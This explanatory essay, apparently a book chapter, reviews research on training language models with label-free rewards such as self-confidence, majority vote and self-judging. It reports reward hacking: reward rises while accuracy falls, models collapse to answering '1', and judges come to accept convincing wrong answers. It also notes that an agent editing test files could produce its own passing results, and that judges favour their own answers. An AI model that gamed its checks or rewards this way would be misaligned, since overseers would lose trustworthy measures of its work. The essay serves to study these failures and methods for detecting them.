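A shorter form will probably bring in more mistaken or malicious reports, and Meta will need enough reviewers to deal with them. If it has them, the changes should raise coverage and lower the proactive rate. In the example of the 10,000 posts, if removals after user reports rise from 12 to 60 while the software still finds 388 posts, coverage rises from 4 to about 4.5 percent and the proactive rate falls from 97 to 87 percent. If Facebook's proactive rate falls in 2027, the likely reason may be that users can report more of what its software misses.

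## Training AI models on their own confidence and majority answers

AI developers can reward a language model during training without knowing whether any of its answers are right, just as Facebook can calculate its proactive rate without knowing how much hate speech it has missed.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to each problem, a program gives each response a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, the program usually compares the final answer with a human-supplied correct answer. Correct answers cost money and become harder to obtain as models approach or overtake the experts who would write them, so developers would like rewards that need no human labels. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies intrinsic rewards, which a program computes only from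 the model's own outputs or probabilities.

### Two ways to reward a model without an answer key

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Confidence-based rewards use these probabilities. One of them is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, y is the response, |y| is the response's length in tokens, and π is the probability the model assigned to each token given the problem and the tokens before it. The reward is at most zero, and it rises toward zero as the model becomes more confident in what it writes.

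Agreement-based rewards compare several responses. The model answers the same problem N times, and each response earns a point if its final answer is the most common one:

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) is the most common of ans(y₁), …, ans(y_N), and 0 otherwise

If five of eight responses end with the answer 12, two with 15 and one with 9, the five with 12 earn a point each.

Both rewards rely on the reasonable assumption that a model is right more often when it is sure of an answer or keeps reaching it. But neither formula includes the correct answer, so a model gets the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one if it is equally confident in both.

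### How a majority answer takes over

He and colleagues work out what the majority reward does to a single problem. They start from a standard training objective: maximise the average reward, minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its previous behaviour. A large β makes change expensive. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Since r is 1 for responses that match the majority and 0 for the rest, only the majority answer gets a boost. If p is its share of all responses before the update, its share afterwards is

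p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is simpler in terms of odds, the share of responses that give the majority answer divided by the share that do not:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. If β is 1 and the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, each full update multiplies the odds of that wrong answer by about 2.72.

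| Share of responses | At the start | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Correct answer | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.04. If the majority answer had been correct, the reward would have risen in exactly the same way and accuracy would have risen too, so a developer who sees only the reward cannot tell the two cases apart.

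He et al. prove that if training continues in this way, the majority answer's share converges to 1. The proof assumes that the same answer stays in the majority throughout, which requires enough samples that chance does not change the result of the vote. It also assumes that every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best solution. In the limit, the model produces only responses that lead to its original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before. If every update reached the best solution, each one would eventually multiply the remaining gap by e^(−1/β), which is about 0.37 when β is 1.

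Real training moves only part of the way at each step. If a step covered a tenth of the distance, the wrong answer in the example would still rise, but from 0.40 to 0.42 instead of 0.64. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained on four maths problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers rose from 7–15 percent of the responses to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps, and none lost its majority. The theorem is less useful for predicting speed, because the main experiments used no penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. Adding a small penalty delayed the eventual decline by only about 40 steps.

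Taking more samples makes the majority answer more stable, but doesn't correct it if the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60 percent of the time, a majority of three samples is wrong 35 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 samples about 2 percent. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that this risk shrinks exponentially with the number of samples whenever the correct answer is the model's most likely one. But if the model gives the correct answer only 40 percent of the time, going from three samples to 101 raises the risk from 65 to 98 percent. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the error due to chance from the error due to a wrong majority. They conclude that identifying a wrong majority generally requires outside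 information, since a model's samples can favor a wrong answer as strongly as a correct one.

### Early gains, then collapse

For their main experiments, He and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They trained one copy on majority answers and another on the true answers, then tested both on problems from three American school competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), with 32 attempts at each problem. At first, the copy trained on majority answers did as well as the other and sometimes better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

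The researchers tried to prevent this by adjusting four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Some settings mattered a great deal. With majority voting, for example, using 32 samples per problem led to collapse within 180 steps, while using eight or fewer kept training stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable, but it also strengthens the push towards whatever answer the majority gives. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When the researchers combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, training collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

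The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards probabilities that are far from uniform, declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Rewards that average confidence over the response led to repetition, because a model can easily predict a repeat of text it has just written. He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably remove the bias towards short answers, but average log-probability was one of the rewards that led to repetition.

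*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The same small model, trained on 7,500 maths problems with majority voting, ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Always answering "1" produces perfect agreement, and the model can do it without reading the problem. The average reward, which included a point for a readable format, rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1.

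Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the smaller one, and it lasted longer. Its accuracy rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent and then fell to 75.1 percent, slightly below where it started, but it did not collapse completely.

He and colleagues also trained the small model on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, to see whether intrinsic rewards correct mistakes or only reinforce existing preferences. They used average log-probability as the reward and checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token. After 100 rounds, this answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model had only become more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

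Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse during majority training also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He and colleagues propose choosing a model by how long it takes to collapse, since this test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as a full training run. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match those that true answers would have given. Detecting it therefore requires true answers, although they say the method needs none.

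### Why many problems can collapse together

The theorem about a single problem does not explain why a model would answer "1" to everything. If the model settled on its original majority answer to each problem, its final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which that answer was right. A model whose majority answer was right on 60 percent of problems at the start would end at 60 percent accuracy, not near zero.

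*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. A model's preference for short answers, or for the number 1, affects its responses to every problem. In Ding's simplified version, the model faces N yes-or-no problems, and its leaning on each is the sum of a part specific to that problem and a shared part that tilts all its answers the same way.

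If p is the chance of answering "yes" and each vote uses three samples, the average pull of one problem's training is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where a positive number means a pull towards "yes". If one problem has a 60 percent chance of "yes" and another has 40 percent, their pulls on the shared part are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random variation then raises the chances to 65 and 45 percent, the pulls become +0.068 and −0.025, and the shared part moves further towards "yes". In a more confident model, with chances of 90 and 10 percent, a similar shift would raise them to about 92 and 12.5 percent. The pulls would then be +0.062 and −0.082, which push the shared part back. With three samples, problems amplify a shared shift while their chance of "yes" is between about 21 and 79 percent, and counteract it outside that range.

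Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each problem has to become confident in its own answer before the common tilt grows large enough to overturn it. The part that belongs to one problem learns only when that problem comes up, but the shared part learns from all of them. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer and the tilt has more time to grow. Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems, above which they all converge on the same answer:

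N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)])

δ is the size of the initial random tilt and λ is the strength of the shared part. F(a) is the pull at the model's initial level of confidence, a, and F* is the largest possible pull. Halving λ roughly quadruples the number of problems that a developer can safely use. A more confident starting model also has a higher limit, and in this simplified model sufficiently confident problems never collapse.

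Ding's simulations fit the formula well. With λ at 0.1 and an initial majority that was right on 80 percent of problems, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80 percent below that number, but above it accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance, while the reward approached its maximum.

Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two sets of three digits had the larger sum. A version built so that no shared tilt could affect its answers never collapsed. Networks did collapse when Ding added a shared tilt back, and more often when the tilt was stronger. This is good evidence that a shared tilt can cause collapse, at least in a small network. But Ding could not reliably predict which networks would collapse. Judging by its initial measurements, one type should have been almost completely safe, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained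 language model, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for such models.

Rewarding the small network for giving a balanced mix of answers across problems stopped it from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It learned an arbitrary rule, unrelated to the sums, that produced about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. A developer who checked only for identical answers would have missed the failure.

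### When majority answers help

Collapse is much less of a problem with few training examples. He and colleagues trained the small model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. None of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all the runs with 512 did.

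Their explanation is that a model can become more confident about a few problems without changing much else. After training on 32 problems, the model's behaviour had moved only about half as far from the original model's as it had after training on 512. Ding's account is compatible with this. With 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times, so its answer to each could settle early, whereas with 16,384 it trained on each about once.

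In test-time training, a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the answers, so a small set of problems is natural. He et al. did this with the 40 problems from AMC 2023. The model's accuracy on them rose and then stayed level, and it also improved on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on. Ye et al. used a bigger model, Qwen2.5-7B. After test-time training on majority answers, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 49 to 78 percent.

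In the same experiments, test-time training on majority answers reduced the number of problems that another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, could solve in repeated attempts. The model originally solved 23 percent of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, although only 7 percent of its individual attempts were right. After training, both figures were 6.67 percent, so the model now solved the same few problems every time and never solved the rest. The theorem predicts this when a correct answer starts in the minority. The change matters a great deal to someone who can generate many answers and check them, but little to someone who wants one answer to each question.

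A model can even improve after training on wrong answers. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. They also trained the model separately on each of six problems, with mostly wrong rewards, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. This second result is weaker because training directly on those two problems had also corrected the answers, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

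*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) suggests why wrong majority votes do so little damage. Training adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to the model. At practical batch sizes, less than 1 percent of the change in a model's response to a problem comes from that problem's own reward. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 problems, but the combined adjustment still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those problems because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong votes.

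Training on imperfect rewards works only if the errors do not push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues took the true rewards and reversed up to 30 percent of them at random. The average adjustment to the model shrank but kept its direction. When they instead reversed about 20 percent according to a shared rule based on response length, the adjustment pointed mostly away from its original direction, and at about 30 percent it pointed slightly backwards. Errors from majority voting behaved like the random ones. In all five models they measured before training, the average adjustments from majority answers and true answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error.

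The improvement also carried over to unseen problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was originally wrong on 66 difficult problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in the samples would produce. Training on true answers still worked better. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with rewards based on majority answers, and to 84.5 percent with rewards based on true answers.

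These findings are consistent with the evidence of collapse, because 20 steps is a short run. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from successive steps were slightly aligned and added up a little faster than random errors would. Ding's model shows how training could amplify a small shared error of this kind. Wilson and colleagues trained only a Qwen model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gains from intrinsic rewards may therefore come from practice at formatting answers correctly.

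Ye and colleagues argue that collapse can be avoided. Their method still rewards a response according to how many other responses agree with it, but training does not directly adjust the tokens of the final answer. The model can increase its reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer, which makes it harder to learn to write "1" regardless of the problem. Training stayed stable for ten passes through the data. When they applied half of the usual adjustment to the answer tokens, accuracy gradually declined, and with three-quarters it collapsed quickly.

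On nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.5 percent before training, 41.4 after training with ordinary majority voting, 43.3 with this method and 43.9 with true answers. The method also uses extra comparisons between responses, so masking answer tokens does not account for the whole gain. For the methods that collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported the best version of the model, which they selected using problems with known answers. The 41.4 percent for majority voting is therefore what a developer can achieve by stopping training at the right moment, and a modest number of true labels may be enough to find that moment.

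This result is strong evidence that not every agreement-based reward soon collapses. A deeper limit remains because the reward still depends on the most common answer. If the model reasons its way to the same wrong answer each time, the method will reward that reasoning.

### Answers that a program can check

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula by comparing numerical values at several points. Programs can also run code on test cases, and proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. He et al. call rewards based on such checks external and consider them more promising for long training runs. The model's confidence does not affect the check, so training can reward a correct answer that the model gives only once in a thousand attempts, which a majority vote would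 almost always reject.

They also count a model's verification of its own arithmetic as an external reward, but the model is then the judge, which raises the separate problem of how well models grade answers they are shown. A compiler or a proof checker is external in a stronger sense, if the model cannot change it. An agent that can edit the test files can produce its own passing result, which makes the reward an internal signal again.

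Even a checker that nobody can tamper with measures only what its designers specified. Suppose developers want a program that sorts any list of numbers and test it on three lists. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one would pass every test but fail on a fourth list. More tests would catch this program, but tests of the output would not show whether the code is secure or whether another programmer can understand it well enough to repair it.

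Formal proofs avoid the problem of untested cases, because a proof covers every case the theorem describes. But the theorem may not match the question somebody wanted to answer. AlphaProof, for example, trained on millions of math problems that software had translated into formal language. If a translation leaves out a condition, the formal statement may be much easier to prove than the original, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of it. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification describes what its users need.

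Many tasks have no such checker. A program can confirm that a summary of a patient's records has fewer than 200 words, but not that it includes the one allergy a surgeon needs to know about.

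## Training AI models on their own verdicts

Developers training a model to summarize patients' records can use another model to grade the summaries, or have the model grade its own. The judge is given the task and the summary but no correct answer to compare the summary with, and its verdict becomes the reward. This costs far less than paying doctors to read every summary. It also lets developers reward a single answer, whereas a majority-answer reward needs several to compare.

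A judge without a reference answer can only assess whether an answer looks right. It will sometimes reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). False positives are more dangerous in training, because a model rewarded for convincing mistakes learns to make more of them.

### From AI feedback to self-rewarding models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful answers with a model's judgements. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit a short list of written principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. It then wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers used these choices to train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward for further training. People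 still labelled which answers were helpful. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants preferred the new one to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm, so the evidence that the method worked came from outside the model.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used no separate preference model. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them itself from 0 to 5. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the improved model. After two such rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9 to 20.4 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its own grading had also improved slightly, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7 percent of pairs, up from 78.7 percent.

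The answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so length may account for some of the gain. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own grading.

Developers have since used self-judging in widely available models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used its model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a single model both to write and to judge, using only a small set of human annotations.

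### A check that the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what a model learns from its own verdicts on problems whose answers are known, but not to the model. Qwen3-4B attempted grade-school maths problems from the standard GSM8K set. Its usual reasoning was switched off, and it could return only a final answer and a trace of its working. This kept its accuracy near 20 percent, as Zhou intended, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to accept.

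In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, graded them itself, and accepted those it scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Zhou then trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected for the same problem. After two rounds, the model answered 1,319 new problems, and Zhou compared each final answer with the correct number. Zhou did not use this comparison in the grading or training.

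On average over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent. Accuracy was 21 percent before training and 20 percent afterwards. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the share accepted stayed near 90 percent and accuracy still did not clearly change.

Zhou also repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, because only the reward differed. After training on those verdicts, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so the model had not simply learned to write longer answers.

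### How large the gap can get

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m its false-negative rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the accuracy, a, gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

In one of Zhou's runs, the trained model got about 266 of the 1,319 problems right, an accuracy of 0.202. The judge accepted 90.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 3.5 percent of the right ones. The share of answers it accepted was therefore higher than the model's accuracy by 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.716. The average gap over the three runs was 0.735.

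By the same formula, the gap was already about 0.51 before training, because the judge accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers. Training added roughly another 0.2.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so that f is 1 and m is 0. It then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. The gap cannot be larger because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but training may not come close to this limit. Zhou's experiments show how close it came in different settings.

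| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap, in points | Gap after training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 89% | 11 | −4 |

There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, where the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. When Zhou let the model reason about maths problems, the gap between accepted and correct answers was small mainly because the model made few mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54 percent of them. A developer could easily take a small gap on easy problems as proof of a good judge, then use the same judge on problems the model usually gets wrong.

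### Why more judges did not help

If the model had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should have caught the mistakes. Zhou showed the answers to a larger Qwen model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, none of which had been used in the training. The figures below come from one run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
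| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

This was the run in which the panel did best. Averaged over all three runs, it accepted 65 percent of wrong answers after training.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. The argument makes three assumptions: the judges respond to the same s, greater plausibility never makes any of them less likely to accept, and their remaining errors are independent once s is fixed. A panel of three that requires unanimity then has a false-positive rate of

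E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

where E means the average over all wrong answers. The right-hand side is the rate a developer would expect if the judges' mistakes had nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a panel of three judges accepts an answer only when all three accept it. Half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, or half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would accept 12.5 percent of wrong answers. But the judges tend to accept the same ones, so the panel accepts about 36.5 percent. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 73 percent. Majority voting fails in the same way, because it also accepts more wrong answers when each judge does. In this example, the share it accepts would rise from 50 to 97 percent.

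The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but the overlap explains only a small part of the panel's failure. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, while unrelated judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted about 497. The greater problem was that two of the judges each accepted more than 90 percent of the wrong answers, so the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone.

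The first assumption is also the easiest to violate. A judge that checked the sums with a calculator would reject a wrong total however convincing it looked, so a panel that included one would work. Zhou accepts that one judge would be enough if it could reject the whole range of plausible mistakes. If the third assumption fails because the judges share other blind spots, the panel does worse than the formula suggests, but if it fails because their remaining errors tend to offset each other, the panel could do better.

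Zhou also used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. The model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, but its accuracy did not change. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers the judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's standard instructions already told the judge to solve each problem independently, but the judge did not have to write down a solution before giving a score. Under a stronger instruction to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers in the sample of 128 problems.

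Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two, and accepted the model's answer only if they matched. Although the judge could see the model's answer throughout, the procedure now accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers, or about one answer in this small sample. A larger test, in which Qwen3-4B solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the model's answers, supports the result. Matching accepted about 1 percent of the wrong answers and 97 percent of the right ones.

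The method works because a judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems as a judge, which limits its false-positive rate to 7 percent. The judge with the stronger instruction accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so its supposedly independent answers must have followed the ones it was checking. Having the judge commit to an answer first resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, where engineering colleges took their own pollution readings instead of reviewing the auditors' reports.

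Matching against an independent solution also worked as a reward. In three training runs, the procedure accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

However, committing to a solution before judging helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a separate test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected the one a judge rated highest. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing to a solution first reduced the gap between the judge's verdicts and the results of hidden tests from 0.38 to 0.23. With the 1.7B model as its own judge, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

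### How far the result reaches

The inflation also occurs outside Qwen models, though not in every training run. When Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The pass rate did not rise in the other two runs.

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards, and the largest gaps came from deliberately preventing a model from reasoning. Few developers would do that, but they do train models on problems the models usually get wrong, and a strong model working on very hard problems might be in a similar position. Zhou's results make this plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

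Suppressing the model's reasoning also gave the remedy an unusual advantage. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of the problems as a judge but only about 20 percent in the restricted format required for its written answers. A model that already reasons as well as it can when writing answers would not have this advantage as a judge. It would also be more likely to repeat its mistakes when judging, and matching would then reward wrong answers it gives consistently, as majority voting does. Zhou notes that the method depends on the model's errors in judging being largely independent of its errors in answering.

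It also requires a short final answer to match. Two good summaries of a patient's records will differ in wording and perhaps in what they include, so a judge cannot grade a summary by writing its own and checking whether the two match.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that grades its own work might also rate that work higher because it is its own. Researchers call this self-preference, and it is hard to measure because a strong model's answers are often better than the alternatives.

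*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of neutral judges to separate legitimate from illegitimate self-preference. When a model prefers its own summary of a news article, the preference counts as legitimate if the neutral judges agree and illegitimate if they prefer the other summary.

On tasks with known answers, researchers can make this distinction without relying on other judges. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct about 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

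These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong when the other was right. Suppose its own answer is right on 96 of 100 such problems, and it chooses that answer every time. If it does the same on 86 percent of the four it gets wrong, it chooses its own answer about 99 times in total and is right in 96 of them. Someone who saw only the overall record would think the model's confidence was justified and miss how rarely it recognises its own mistakes.

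A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may find the problem too hard rather than favour its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, authorship could not explain the preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured exceeded this control. On maths problems, the excess disappeared for several models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

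Some of the stronger models still had a real preference for their own answers. On a broad test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's, and Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely. These estimates are based on only 58 and 50 questions, respectively.

Removing favouritism would solve only part of the problem with using verdicts as rewards. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because it can't work out the right one rewards that answer just as much as a judge that recognises the answer as its own. In Zhou's study, Llama and Gemma also accepted Qwen's wrong answers, even though those answers were not their own.

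Favouritism matters more when developers use judges to compare models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges lists of yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check, such as whether a piece of code passes a particular test. GPT-5 judged 97 percent of the coding criteria correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of an unrelated model. This may be partly because a strong model's failures are harder to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted when they controlled for difficulty. Using a panel of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, which could reverse the order of leading models.

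In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that more capable models were often no less biased toward their own answers. They used pairs of answers that two other models had rated almost equally good, so that quality gave the judge little reason to prefer either. Having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

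Telling a judge who wrote something can create a bias where none was visible before. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, which removed clues from writing style. When the models graded the selections without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and set aside two judges whose ratings on each criterion fell mostly on two neighbouring scores. The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale compared with the second, regardless of which model had made the selection. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, but a judge may still recognise its own answers by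 their style.

Changing the judge itself is less precise. Barzdukas and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B while it compared summaries. Three versions of the adjustment reversed 97 percent of the model's illegitimate preferences, but they also reversed between 47 and 93 percent of its legitimate ones. Adjustments like these mostly reverse the model's preferences regardless of whether they are legitimate.

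### Verdicts tied to known results

A model can usefully judge its own work if developers train it to judge using results that somebody has checked. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote scoring criteria for each part of a task and then graded its own attempts. Training with these grades gave an average success rate of 72.3 percent, compared with 73.1 percent when Kimi, a much stronger outside model, wrote the criteria and graded the attempts. The difference was within normal variation between runs.

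The researchers then trained the small model to write criteria that separated verified successes from verified failures, and its success rate rose to 74.8 percent. Rewarding it for criteria that merely spread the scores out made performance worse. This is an exception to the idea that an outside judge is always better, although the model's grading still depended on outside evidence about which attempts had succeeded.

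Developers can also add the model's verdict to a reward for correct answers. *AudioRSI* (2026) does this for questions about audio recordings. A copy of the model compares the reasoning behind several of the model's answers and gives each answer a score. The method multiplies this score by a fixed weight and adds it to the answer's reward for being right. If a right answer earns one point and the weight is 0.5, a wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning earns half a point, less than any right answer. But among right answers, the model can still earn more for reasoning that only looks sound.

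## How to test whether a signal still tracks its outcome

A developer can collect a model's judgments of its own answers almost for free, but has to pay somebody to find out which answers are right. For platforms and regulators, too, signals cost less to collect than outcomes. All three can still test a signal by measuring the outcome in a few well-chosen cases.

### Random sampling

Suppose a platform wants to estimate prevalence, the share of views that break its rules, and the true figure is 5 in 10,000. It picks n views at random and has reviewers label them. If p is the true share, the estimate will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in about 95 percent of samples. To keep that margin to 20 percent of p, the platform needs

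n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p = 96.04 × 0.9995/0.0005 ≈ 192,000

Labeling the sample at 30 seconds a label takes 1,600 hours, most of a year's work for one reviewer. The sample will contain about 96 violations, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. A rule that users break in one view out of 100 would need only about 9,500 labels. Halving the margin to 10 percent would quadruple the number of labels needed.

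Platforms can reduce the cost by sampling riskier material more heavily. Suppose software can pick out 2 percent of views that contain 80 percent of the violations. Then 2 percent of the views in this risky group break the rules, compared with about one in 10,000 of the rest. The cheapest plan labels about 13,700 risky views and 48,300 others, a total of 62,000 instead of 192,000. The platform then weights each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views:

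0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.0102% ≈ 0.05%

Reviewers would find about 273 violations in the risky group and only five in the rest. Those five represent a fifth of all violations, and most of the uncertainty comes from them. But a platform that skipped the rest to save money would never discover a new kind of scam that its software missed.

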